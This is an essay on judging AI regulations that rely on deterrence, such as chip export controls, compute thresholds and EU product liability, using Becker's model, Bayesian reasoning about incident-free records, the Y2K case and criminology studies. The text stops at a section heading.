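# Judging AI rules whose benefit is deterrence

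## What deterrence is, and which AI rules depend on it

Deterrence occurs when someone who would otherwise commit an act refrains because they expect to lose more than they would gain. Criminologists study it in connection with policing and prison, strategists with war, and economists with fines, inspections and lawsuits. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a short guide from the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh what they would gain from a crime against what they would lose.

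Governments now regulate artificial intelligence partly to deter harmful acts. Supporters of export controls on AI chips expect them to discourage smuggling, and supporters of compute thresholds and liability rules expect them to discourage reckless training runs and careless releases. This benefit is hard to measure because a lack of smuggling records could mean either that the controls deterred smugglers or, as a critic might argue, that nobody was planning to smuggle. To tell which is true, evaluators need to know what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual), and in particular how often the harmful act would have occurred (the base rate).

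### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its standard form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). For someone who is indifferent to risk as such, the model comes down to one inequality. The person commits the offence if

g > p × F

where g is the gain, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty, all in money terms. The chance p is the certainty of punishment, and F is its severity.

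Suppose a smuggler would make $2 million on a shipment of AI chips and lose $20 million if caught. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. That is less than the gain, so the smuggler goes ahead. At 10% the expected loss equals the gain, and at 15% it is $3 million, so the smuggler decides against it.

According to NIJ, the certainty of a penalty deters real offenders far more than its severity. In the inequality, the two are interchangeable, so tripling the penalty to $60 million at a 5% chance has exactly the same effect as tripling the chance. That would make rare, heavy penalties the cheaper way to deter, because writing a longer sentence into law costs a state less than hiring more inspectors.

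Deterrence depends on the smuggler's own estimate of p, the chance of getting caught. A customs service could catch 15% of shipments and still not deter smugglers who believe it catches 5%. The penalty, F, deters only up to what the smuggler can actually lose. If the smuggler works through a shell company with $5 million in it, and nobody goes to prison, a 15% chance of getting caught has an expected cost of $750,000, and the smuggler still sends the shipment.

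In the model, marginal deterrence is the extra effect of a rule beyond the penalties and obstacles that would exist without it. Suppose ordinary customs and fraud law already produces an 11% chance of losing the $20 million, an expected loss of $2.2 million. A smuggler with $2 million to gain is already deterred, so a new export rule that raises the chance to 15% doesn't change that person's decision. A rival who expects to make $2.5 million would ship at 11% but not at 15%, where the expected loss is $3 million. Only the rival counts as deterred by the new rule, although neither smuggler ships once it is in force.

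### Denial, delay and information

Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of a penalty after the act. Denial makes the act harder or impossible, whatever the person wants. Prison does some of both, because the threat of it may deter people and prisoners cannot burgle houses while they are locked up, an effect criminologists call incapacitation.

The prospect of failure can deter too. If suppliers' checks let through only two in five suspicious orders, the expected gain for the smuggler with the 5% chance of getting caught falls from $2 million to $800,000. That is less than the expected loss of $1 million, so the smuggler does not try. If the smuggler had tried and been refused, that would have been denial, and the rejected order would be evidence of it.

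Two other benefits are often called deterrence. One is delay, a weaker form of denial in which the actor still succeeds, but later or at greater expense. The other is information, since a rule can require firms to tell regulators things that regulators would not otherwise know. Outsiders can count signs of both, such as late deliveries or filed reports. A rule can therefore be worth having without deterring anyone, and good evidence of denial or disclosure does not show that anyone held back out of fear.

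### Export controls on AI chips

Under the American controls, a seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in those places. BIS reviews most licence applications under a presumption of denial. The main exception, set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS decides these applications case by case if the seller certifies, among other things, that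 US customers will not have to wait and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the shipments of that chip to US customers.

The newest chip rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or more than 570 H200-class chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent.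 The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

Congress may go further. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a set of stricter chip bills to the annual defence act, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills, which were not yet law, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

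For Chinese AI developers, American chip export controls work by denial, or more realistically by delay and extra cost, because the developers want the chips whatever Washington threatens and most American penalties do not reach them. BIS describes its aim the same way, saying the November restrictions will "undermine the ability" of such companies to train advanced models on American chips. Deterrence applies instead to the people who could supply the chips anyway, such as distributors, freight brokers and data-centre operators. They have something to lose, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. So denying chips to a developer in Shenzhen depends largely on deterring a middleman in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, and a claim that the controls "work" usually combines the two effects. BIS is also trying to deter governments from tolerating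 evasion. It says it will watch for countries that do and may respond with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

The penalties for breaking chip export controls are severe on paper, but it is less certain that violators will be caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer, lists abilities that the controls assume but do not supply, including checking who uses a chip after its sale, spotting diversion through third countries and blocking equivalent access through the cloud. The November rule is meant to stop circumvention through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026), but it too depends on what the seller knows about the customer. Trade and court records are the place to check how often the authorities catch violators.

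The controls also bring in information. An applicant under the January policy must report how many units of the chip it has shipped in the United States, list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, and have an independent laboratory test the goods.

That January policy also includes a rare official estimate of how many acts a rule was discouraging. BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when review is case by case than when they face a presumption of denial. The estimate was made for a paperwork budget and covers lawful applications, so it doesn't measure smuggling. But it shows that, in routine paperwork, the agency assumed the prospect of refusal deters companies from applying.

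### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 of these operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

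In the United States, state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was revoked in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and developers above the threshold to report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

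These laws allow developers to train and release large models as long as they complete the required assessments and reports. The direct benefit is therefore mostly information. Regulators learn which models exist above the threshold, what risks their developers see, and what has gone wrong. The EU's law also works partly by denial, because the Commission can require changes to a model. Deterrence keeps the reports honest and, if supporters are right, makes developers more careful than they would be if nobody were checking.

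A provider with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If skipping a proper risk assessment saves it €5 million, then by Becker's inequality any chance of the full fine above about 1.7% should be enough to deter it. But the full fine is an unlikely first response. The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them, so a provider that falls short can expect talks before a penalty. Dialogue may well be the better way to get information from companies, but it lowers the expected cost of a first offence.

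Detection is uncertain too. Ansari points out that the EU and the revoked American order both relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them or to find an undeclared run. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In California the penalty is also low, because a million dollars is little to a developer that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. The case for that law therefore has to rest on the information it makes public.

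A threshold can also discourage something that no legislator set out to discourage, which is crossing it.

### Liability rules

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A major current change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for damage from a defect without the victim having to prove fault. The consolidated text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026", so the first products covered are those that reach the market on 9 December. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May.

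The 9th is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, and some will miss it. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Separate EU rules on AI liability remain in dispute, and lawmakers split in October over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

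The firms to be deterred are those that would otherwise sell a defective system or neglect it afterwards. A faulty update or a missing security update can trigger liability for as long as the manufacturer controls the software. The law does not work by denial, because a court that awards damages does not take the product off the market, and nobody needs a licence to release one. Lawsuits do produce some information, because judges can order a company to disclose evidence, but it comes late. Compensation is a separate benefit, since an injured person gets paid whether or not the threat of paying made any firm more careful. Article 1 of the directive is about the internal market, consumer protection and compensation. Anyone who defends the law as a way to prevent careless releases is relying almost entirely on deterrence.

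Becker's inequality still applies, but p becomes the chance that harm occurs, the victim sues and the victim wins. Suppose a developer can save €1 million by skipping a round of tests, and that skipping them will cause €3 million of harm on average. If every victim recovered in full, the developer would test. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the developer expects to pay €750,000 and skips the tests, even though they would prevent more harm than they cost. Strict liability raises p because the victim no longer has to prove fault, and that increase over ordinary negligence law is the directive's marginal deterrence.

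Some harms fall outside the directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injury to people but not for money the agent loses, so the directive gives it no new reason to guard against that loss. Claims also lapse ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 where an injury is slow to appear, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is about as strong for a disaster that would cost a hundred times its assets as for one that would just bankrupt it.

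## What a record without incidents can and cannot show

Suppose a government starts licensing large AI training runs, and ten years go by without a serious accident. Supporters credit the rule, and critics answer that there was never anything to prevent. The ten years without an accident give very little support to either side, and probability theory lets us calculate fairly exactly how much.

### Ten quiet years

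Treat accidents as random events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If the rate is r accidents a year, the chance of none in T years is

P(no accidents) = e^(−r × T)

where e is about 2.718. (To derive it, cut the T years into many short intervals, each with a tiny chance of an accident, and multiply together the chances that each one passes quietly.) If accidents happen once every 20 years on average, r is 0.05 and the chance of ten quiet years is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

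Consider three hypotheses about the licensing rule. The first is that accidents would happen at a rate of 0.05 a year and the rule does nothing to change this. The second is that the rule halves that rate to 0.025. The third is that the rate is only 0.005 a year, with or without the rule. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule for someone who starts out thinking all three are equally likely. Each starting belief is multiplied by the chance of a decade without accidents under that hypothesis, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

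| Hypothesis | Accidents a year | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does nothing | 0.05 | 0.61 | 33% | 26% |
| The rule halves the danger | 0.025 | 0.78 | 33% | 33% |
| The danger was always tiny | 0.005 | 0.95 | 33% | 41% |

The decade without incidents is only 1.28 times as likely if the rule halves the danger as if the rule does nothing. If there was never much danger, such a decade is 1.57 times as likely as if the rule does nothing and 1.22 times as likely as if the rule halves the danger. Someone who began by giving each of these three explanations a one-in-three chance would still give the rule a one-in-three chance of working ten years later.

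People with firmer opinions hardly change their minds either. A supporter who gives 60% to "the rule halves the danger" and 20% to each alternative still gives it 60% after the decade. A critic who gives 60% to "the danger was always tiny" and 20% to each alternative raises that 60% to 67%. Both have reasoned correctly. They disagree because they started with different views of the base rate, and a decade without incidents provides almost no information about it.

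A longer record without incidents is stronger evidence that the rate has fallen, but the evidence builds slowly. Such a record is ten times as likely under a halved rate as under an unchanged one only when e^(0.025 × T) reaches 10, which takes about 92 years. No AI rule is likely to stay the same for that long.

If the rule halves the accident rate, from one every twenty years to one every forty, it prevents an average of a quarter of an accident per decade. The chance that it prevented at least one in that decade is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. So even a rule that works as well as its supporters hope will have prevented nothing in nearly four decades out of five. It may still be worth having if an accident would be bad enough, which break-even analysis can help assess.

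Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that if a complication has not occurred in n patients (more than about 30), the risk could still be as high as 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can therefore rule out only a risk above 3%. With years in place of patients, ten years without an accident rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, or roughly one accident every three years. Ruling out a rate as high as one accident every 20 years takes 60 years without one.

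Using that upper limit in a policy calculation to be safe would be a mistake, though, because the regulator would then be assuming an accident every three years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not happened yet, warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For an AI rule, being candid means publishing the starting estimate of the danger and the reasons for it, because that estimate will largely determine the result.

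Scholars of war have run into the same limit with real data in debating whether the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Up to 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average, and from 1940 to 2003 every 12.8 years, so the rate roughly halved, as in the licensing example. Clauset then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, keeping the dates of the wars and drawing their sizes at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years beyond 2003 before it stood out from chance. Even with no large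 wars at all, this would take only a few decades less. Clauset concludes that there may have been a change, but not a dramatic one.

The data on the worst wars are even sparser. Conflicts with more than five million casualties have occurred about 93 years apart on average, according to *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). By the formula above, if the risk had not changed, there would be no such war in a sixty-year period slightly more than half the time, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

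### When a quiet record counts for more

A record without accidents is much stronger evidence if people know how many accidents to expect without the rule. Suppose there had been an accident every two years on average before the rule came in. Ten years without one would have only a 0.7% chance if the rule did nothing, and would be 12 times as likely if it halved the rate. AI rules rarely have a baseline like that, because legislators are trying to act before the first disaster.

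Medical researchers get their baseline from a control group. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that a trial with no adverse events among the treated patients and a moderate number among the others is clear evidence that the treatment protects people. The same logic would work for countries. Suppose that ten countries adopt a rule and ten similar ones do not, and that eight accidents follow, all in countries without the rule. If the rule made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1 in 256. With AI, the groups are hard to keep apart, because a model trained in one country is usually on sale in the others within days.

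It also matters how hard anyone looked for incidents. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. For a rule on training runs, the second question means counting runs as well as years. Ten years with five large runs a year is a far weaker test than ten years with five hundred a year.

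### Counting the common acts

The acts that lead to rare disasters may be common, and common acts are much easier to study. Suppose smugglers make 100 attempts a year to get controlled chips out, and a new rule cuts that to 50. Random variation in a count of 100 is about 10 either way, so a year with 50 attempts would be very hard to explain as luck. That count is more than four million times as likely under a halved rate as under an unchanged one. On average, the evidence would favor a halved rate by ten to one after about eight weeks, compared with 92 years for the rare accident.

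Evaluators should therefore measure behavior that can precede a disaster and happens often enough for a change to show within a year or two. For export controls, this includes orders with a false end user. For compute thresholds, it includes late or incomplete safety reports and releases made before the required assessment is done. For liability, a good measure is how long manufacturers leave known security flaws unpatched.

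Officials see only the attempts they catch, and that number depends on how hard they look. If inspectors catch 10% of 100 attempts before the rule and 20% of 50 attempts afterwards, they make ten seizures in both years, and the seizure statistics don't show that smuggling halved. Officials can avoid this problem by holding the search constant, for example by auditing the same number of randomly chosen orders each year. Even an audit that caught a steady 10% of attempts would help. A fall from ten cases a year to five would then be about 4.6 times as likely if the rate of attempts had halved as if it had not changed, which is stronger evidence than the quiet decade provided.

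It is harder to establish whether the common act actually leads towards the disaster. Suppose 90 of the 100 smuggling attempts come from small traders with a few chips each, and ten come from networks that supply whole data centres. A rule that deters 50 of the small traders would halve the number of attempts, but most of the computing power would still be smuggled. Counting chips instead of attempts would reveal this. It is less clear what to count for training runs, because the developers who file their reports late may not be the ones who would take serious risks. Upstream evidence can show that a rule changes behaviour, but evaluators must still assume how much that change reduces the chance of a disaster, and they should state this assumption separately.

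### Claims that no observation could refute

A claim can also be impossible to refute because of how its supporters state it. Computer security has had this problem for decades. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that a single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that one is secure, since attackers may not have got to it yet.

No one can refute the claim that a password needs at least eight characters to be safe, because no one can observe that a shorter password will never be guessed. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a believer in the rule can answer that he has just been lucky so far. By contrast, one successful guess of an eight-character password would refute the claim that eight characters are enough. So new attacks can always add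 a defence to the list, but a record without incidents can never remove one.

Herley concludes that mistakes accumulate, because nobody ever finds out that a measure was useless. He also concludes that nobody can rank the measures by importance, because the claims behind them rest on assumptions that cannot be compared with data. The list of measures can grow until it is impossible to follow. Someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

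According to Herley, redefining security doesn't help much. If an organisation defines it as meeting a list of design goals, anyone can check whether a system meets them, but not whether the goals were necessary for avoiding harm. The organisation could instead call a system insecure whenever a bad outcome *can* happen, but then showing that a system is secure means showing that a bad outcome is impossible, which nobody can observe.

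A claim that a rule deters is hard to test because it usually means that somebody would have done the harmful thing without the rule. If the government repeals the rule and a quiet year follows, supporters can say that the accident has not happened yet. If an accident happens while the rule is in force, they can say that it would have happened sooner without the rule, or that the rule should be stricter. The claim is even harder to test when a threat keeps the occasion for harm from arising at all, as may happen between states.

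Herley's ratchet is a claim about evidence, but governments do repeal rules. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule without ever having enforced it, so it had no record of the rule's effects and had to base the decision on other grounds.

One objection is that security is a matter of degree, since most people claim that a rule makes things better, and few claim that it is strictly necessary. In a blog post titled *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, the security expert Schneier (2016) calls Herley's argument mostly true but adds that analysts can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures. A reader commented below the post that security is a spectrum.

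Herley's paper tests a version of this. If a measure improves security, people who use it should suffer less harm than people who don't. Suppose researchers compare the two groups and find no difference. A supporter has three good replies:

- The measure is a second line of defence. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers currently have an easier way in, and will turn to this one when it closes.
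- The attack is too rare for the study to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years.

Any of these may be true. But if supporters can always appeal to one of them, no result counts against the measure, and "it makes things better" is as unfalsifiable as "it is necessary".

The objection therefore partly succeeds. "The rule cuts the accident rate from 0.05 to 0.025" is a claim of degree that is precise enough to be false, which solves the logical problem. But testing it would still take about a century. In a comment under Schneier's post, Herley agreed that people should talk about cost-effectiveness much more than they do, but said that progress is hard if an appeal to "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can outweigh the lack of any visible improvement.

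Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. For lifeboats, the claim becomes that when ships sink, more passengers survive on those with lifeboats. For chip controls, it might be that distributors who get a suspicious offer are less likely to accept it now than before the rule. Researchers could check that within months.

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, recommends that defenders attack their own systems, repair whatever fails, and attack again. A regulator could similarly send undercover buyers to chip distributors. A refused order would be evidence of denial, but it would be evidence of deterrence only if the distributor refused because it feared a penalty.

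### The Year 2000 bug

Successful preparation can look unnecessary afterwards, because the harm it prevented never appears. The Year 2000 bug is a well-documented case of this preparedness paradox. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Governments and companies feared widespread failures at midnight on 31 December 1999, but very little went wrong after they spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States and perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide.

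There is good evidence that the Y2K danger was real, and the best of it comes from tests before 2000, in which engineers set computers' clocks forward to see what the unrepaired systems would do. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led a consulting firm's work on the problem, describes several such tests. When a Swedish nuclear utility moved its clocks to 1 January 2000, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler assembly plant, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out.

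Some systems also went unrepaired. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that a Sheffield hospital failed to protect its software, which then miscalculated mothers' ages and gave 150 pregnant women wrong results. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late to have abortions. Staff thought an unusual mix of women was coming through, so nobody noticed the error for more than four months, and during that time an outsider would have seen no incident there.

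There is also a serious case that most of the money was wasted. The economist John Quiggin, who had been sceptical before the date, argues this in *The Y2K scare* (2005), though he accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems. He notes that the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as financial years and forward-looking calculations reached 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so by Gartner's proportions few failures were to be expected in 2000. Quiggin also points out that Italy and many small firms and schools started late and did little, yet had few problems.

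Forecasts for computer chips built into other equipment support Quiggin. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that analysts first projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail, then cut the estimate to 0.001% after tests in the last months of 1999. The original failure rate for these chips was therefore at least 2,000 times too high.

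The comparison with Italy is weaker than it looks because Italy also spent money on the problem. Thomas cites estimates that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, or about $97 per telephone line against $195 in the United States. Latecomers also benefited from earlier work by others, since suppliers had already corrected their products and the repair tools had become cheap and fast. Comparing other countries with Italy therefore understates what the repairs achieved. Quiggin replies that if latecomers could manage so cheaply, Australia should have copied them. That is a fair point about Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that the whole world could have waited, since somebody had to fix the products and build the tools.

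The tests and comparisons suggest that the danger was real in some critical systems and that much of the checking elsewhere was excessive. Quiggin and Thomas are closer to this view than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously and fixed the others when they failed, and Thomas concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. The quiet New Year did almost nothing to settle the matter, and Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" when it passed.

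Some of those victories were of the kind Herley describes. The Senate committee judged the American spending necessary and found the good results at home "not unexpected". It admitted some surprise that less prepared countries had also done well, and offered four reasons, including poor information about how prepared those countries were. Widespread failures abroad would have supported the same verdict, so it is hard to see what outcome would have counted against it. Officials also had good reason to prefer this verdict because, as Quiggin notes, anyone who argued for doing less risked blame if a system failed, while anyone who argued for doing more could always credit the programme if none did. Officials deciding whether to relax an AI rule face the same incentives.

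The opposite mistake is to treat "nothing happened" as proof that the effort was wasted. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* reports that after January 1, 2000, many people came to believe the problem had been overblown, and pointed to countries such as South Korea and Russia. Thomas complains that the episode has since been used to argue for ignoring other expert warnings, such as those about climate change. But in the ten-year example of a rare accident, a record without incidents was only 1.22 times as likely if the danger was tiny as if the rule halved a real danger. Such a record gives critics little support for claiming that the rule was pointless.

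A record without incidents is a worse guide to the future if the danger is growing, as many people believe it is with AI. Suppose the accident rate starts at 0.01 a year and doubles every two years. The chance of a decade without an accident is still about 41%, but the chance of an accident in the year after that is more than one in four. Someone who took the quiet decade as a forecast would relax the rule when the danger was higher than at any time in those ten years.

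### Writing a deterrence claim that can fail

Both faults are harder to commit if supporters say in advance what would prove them wrong. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that naming this evidence forces people to clarify vague words and state hidden assumptions. "No true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge" can't be refuted until someone defines "true Scotsman", and "Export controls deter serious smugglers" has the same problem with "serious".

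A testable version needs to say who is deterred, from which act, by how much and by when. It also needs to say what each rival explanation predicts. BIS's rule of November 2026 on sales to data centres could be put like this:

*Fearing prosecution, distributors in Malaysia and Singapore will place half as many chip orders with a false end user in the year to 19 November 2027 as in the year before.*

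To test the claim, auditors would trace 1,000 randomly chosen orders from each year to the real user. Suppose they find 40 false ones in the year before the rule. If the claim is right, they should find about 20 in the year after the rule. BIS could announce beforehand that a count above 30 will mean the claim has failed. If the true average has fallen to 20, the count will exceed 30 only about 1.3% of the time, so a good rule is unlikely to fail by chance. If the average is still 40, the count will be 30 or below about 6% of the time, so a useless rule would occasionally pass. A larger audit would reduce both errors.

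Passing would show that false orders fell, but something other than fear of prosecution could have caused the drop. Suppliers may be turning smugglers away. Chinese buyers may want fewer smuggled chips, for instance because they can now buy H200s legally. Or the trade may have moved to another country. Each explanation leaves a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | False orders in Malaysia and Singapore | Share of false orders that suppliers refuse | Black-market price in China | False orders elsewhere |
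|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of prosecution | Fall | No change | Rises | No change |
| Denial by suppliers | Little change at first | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Lower demand | Fall | No change | Falls | Fall |
| Displacement | Fall | No change | Little change | Rise |

The price column is the most useful because it distinguishes a fall in supply from a fall in demand. The patterns can mix. For example, if refusals rise first and false orders fall some months later, smugglers may be giving up because they expect to fail, which is deterrence through denial. False orders would also seem to fall if smugglers had learned to forge better paperwork, so the auditors need to count chips in data centres as well as read documents.

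Supporters of the other rules could make similar predictions. A supporter of the EU's new liability law could predict that manufacturers will patch reported security flaws in AI products a third faster within two years of 9 December 2026, and that products outside the law will show no such change. A supporter of a compute threshold could predict that fewer developers above it will release a model before finishing the required risk assessment. If the prediction fails, supporters would have to defend the rule by pointing to the information it brings in or the acts it makes harder.

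## Experiments and statistics on crime and punishment

Criminologists have tested deterrence claims since the 1960s, with far better data than anyone has on AI rules. Police forces record millions of crimes, neighbouring states punish the same offence differently, and some cities have let researchers randomly choose which streets get extra patrols. Most researchers now agree that adding police reduces crime, but after decades of work they cannot say whether the death penalty raises or lowers the murder rate.

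### Police numbers

Cities tend to hire police when crime is rising, so a simple comparison can make police look ineffective. Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, argue that errors in the official counts of police officers have distorted the results more than this has. If the records show that a city hired 50 officers when it hired none, crime won't fall, and a researcher will conclude that hiring does little. Chalfin and McCrary had two separate counts for 242 American cities from 1960 to 2010, one from police records and one from a government survey. They used each count to correct the other, which works as long as the errors in the two are unrelated. They found that researchers who ignored the errors had probably underestimated the effect of police by a factor of about five.

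Chalfin and McCrary's corrected estimate is an elasticity of about −0.5, which means that a city that employs 10% more officers can expect about 5% less crime, with each crime weighted by its cost. Violent crime falls more than property crime. If cities hire more officers when crime rises, the true effect is probably larger, because such hiring makes police look less effective than they are. In the published version, *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), they note that researchers who use natural experiments find effects of similar size.

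In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force, an extreme natural experiment that the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes in *Deterrence*. Robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, while crimes like fraud, which depend less on whether an officer is in sight, changed less. Naming a false buyer on an order for AI chips is a kind of fraud, so the effect of police on robbery may be a poor guide to how policing would affect it.

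### Patrols, and whether crime moves

Crime is concentrated in a small share of places. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Criminologists call such places hot spots, and they suit experiments because a city has many of them. In the first trial, also in Minneapolis, the police roughly doubled patrols at a randomly chosen set of hot spots. Nagin reports that calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the hot spots where patrols were unchanged.

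Many cities have since repeated the exercise. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, and crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised trials, which suggests that weaker research designs overstate the effect of policing.

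Braga and colleagues found that crime in the streets around the extra patrols was more likely to fall than to rise, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols stop. This is evidence against the objection that patrols displace crime, for example when a burglar sees a patrol car and walks round the corner.

Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, had reason to doubt the results of earlier trials of hot-spot policing. The median trial had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some researchers had looked for displaced crime only a block or two away. Blattman, Green and colleagues ran a trial with the city of Bogotá on 1,919 streets. For eight months the police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 streets, from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also improved lighting and cleaning on 201 streets, some of which got the extra patrols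 too. The researchers tracked crime on the streets in the trial and on 77,848 others within 250 metres.

The programme prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, too few to rule out chance. Across the whole city, the best estimate is that crime rose by about 800, or 2%. That increase could also be due to chance, but the data appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2% to 3%. A trial with 30 hot spots would be very unlikely to detect displacement on this scale. One extra crime per hundred nearby streets would be too small a change to notice locally, but across Bogotá it would add up to nearly 800.

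Property crime accounted for the increase, rising by an estimated 990 while violent crime fell by 177. The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief still wants money after the patrol has gone past, whereas someone about to start a fight may calm down. They cite similar cases of drug traffickers in Mexico moving to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in an Indian experiment taking other roads to avoid checkpoints.

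Another Latin American study seems to contradict this. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, examined 3,423 surprise police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil. Violent crime nearby fell by 35%, rose by 6% just after the police left, and then stayed low for two or three days. They found no displacement within 1.5 km. The study was not randomised, but the police chose sites to catch traffic offenders, not in response to violent crime, which removes the most obvious bias. The results from the two cities may be compatible, because Carvalho and Guerra counted only violent crime, and the crime that moved in Bogotá was property crime.

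Chip smuggling is more like drug trafficking than a street fight, because the buyer still wants the chips after a distributor in Singapore refuses the order, and can pay someone in another country to try to get them. Anyone evaluating a chip rule should therefore expect displacement until the evidence suggests otherwise, and should look for it well beyond the countries where enforcement has increased. An evaluation limited to Malaysia and Singapore would miss smuggling that moved to other countries, just as a policing study that checks only the next block would miss crime that moved farther away.

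### Deterrence without the prison cell

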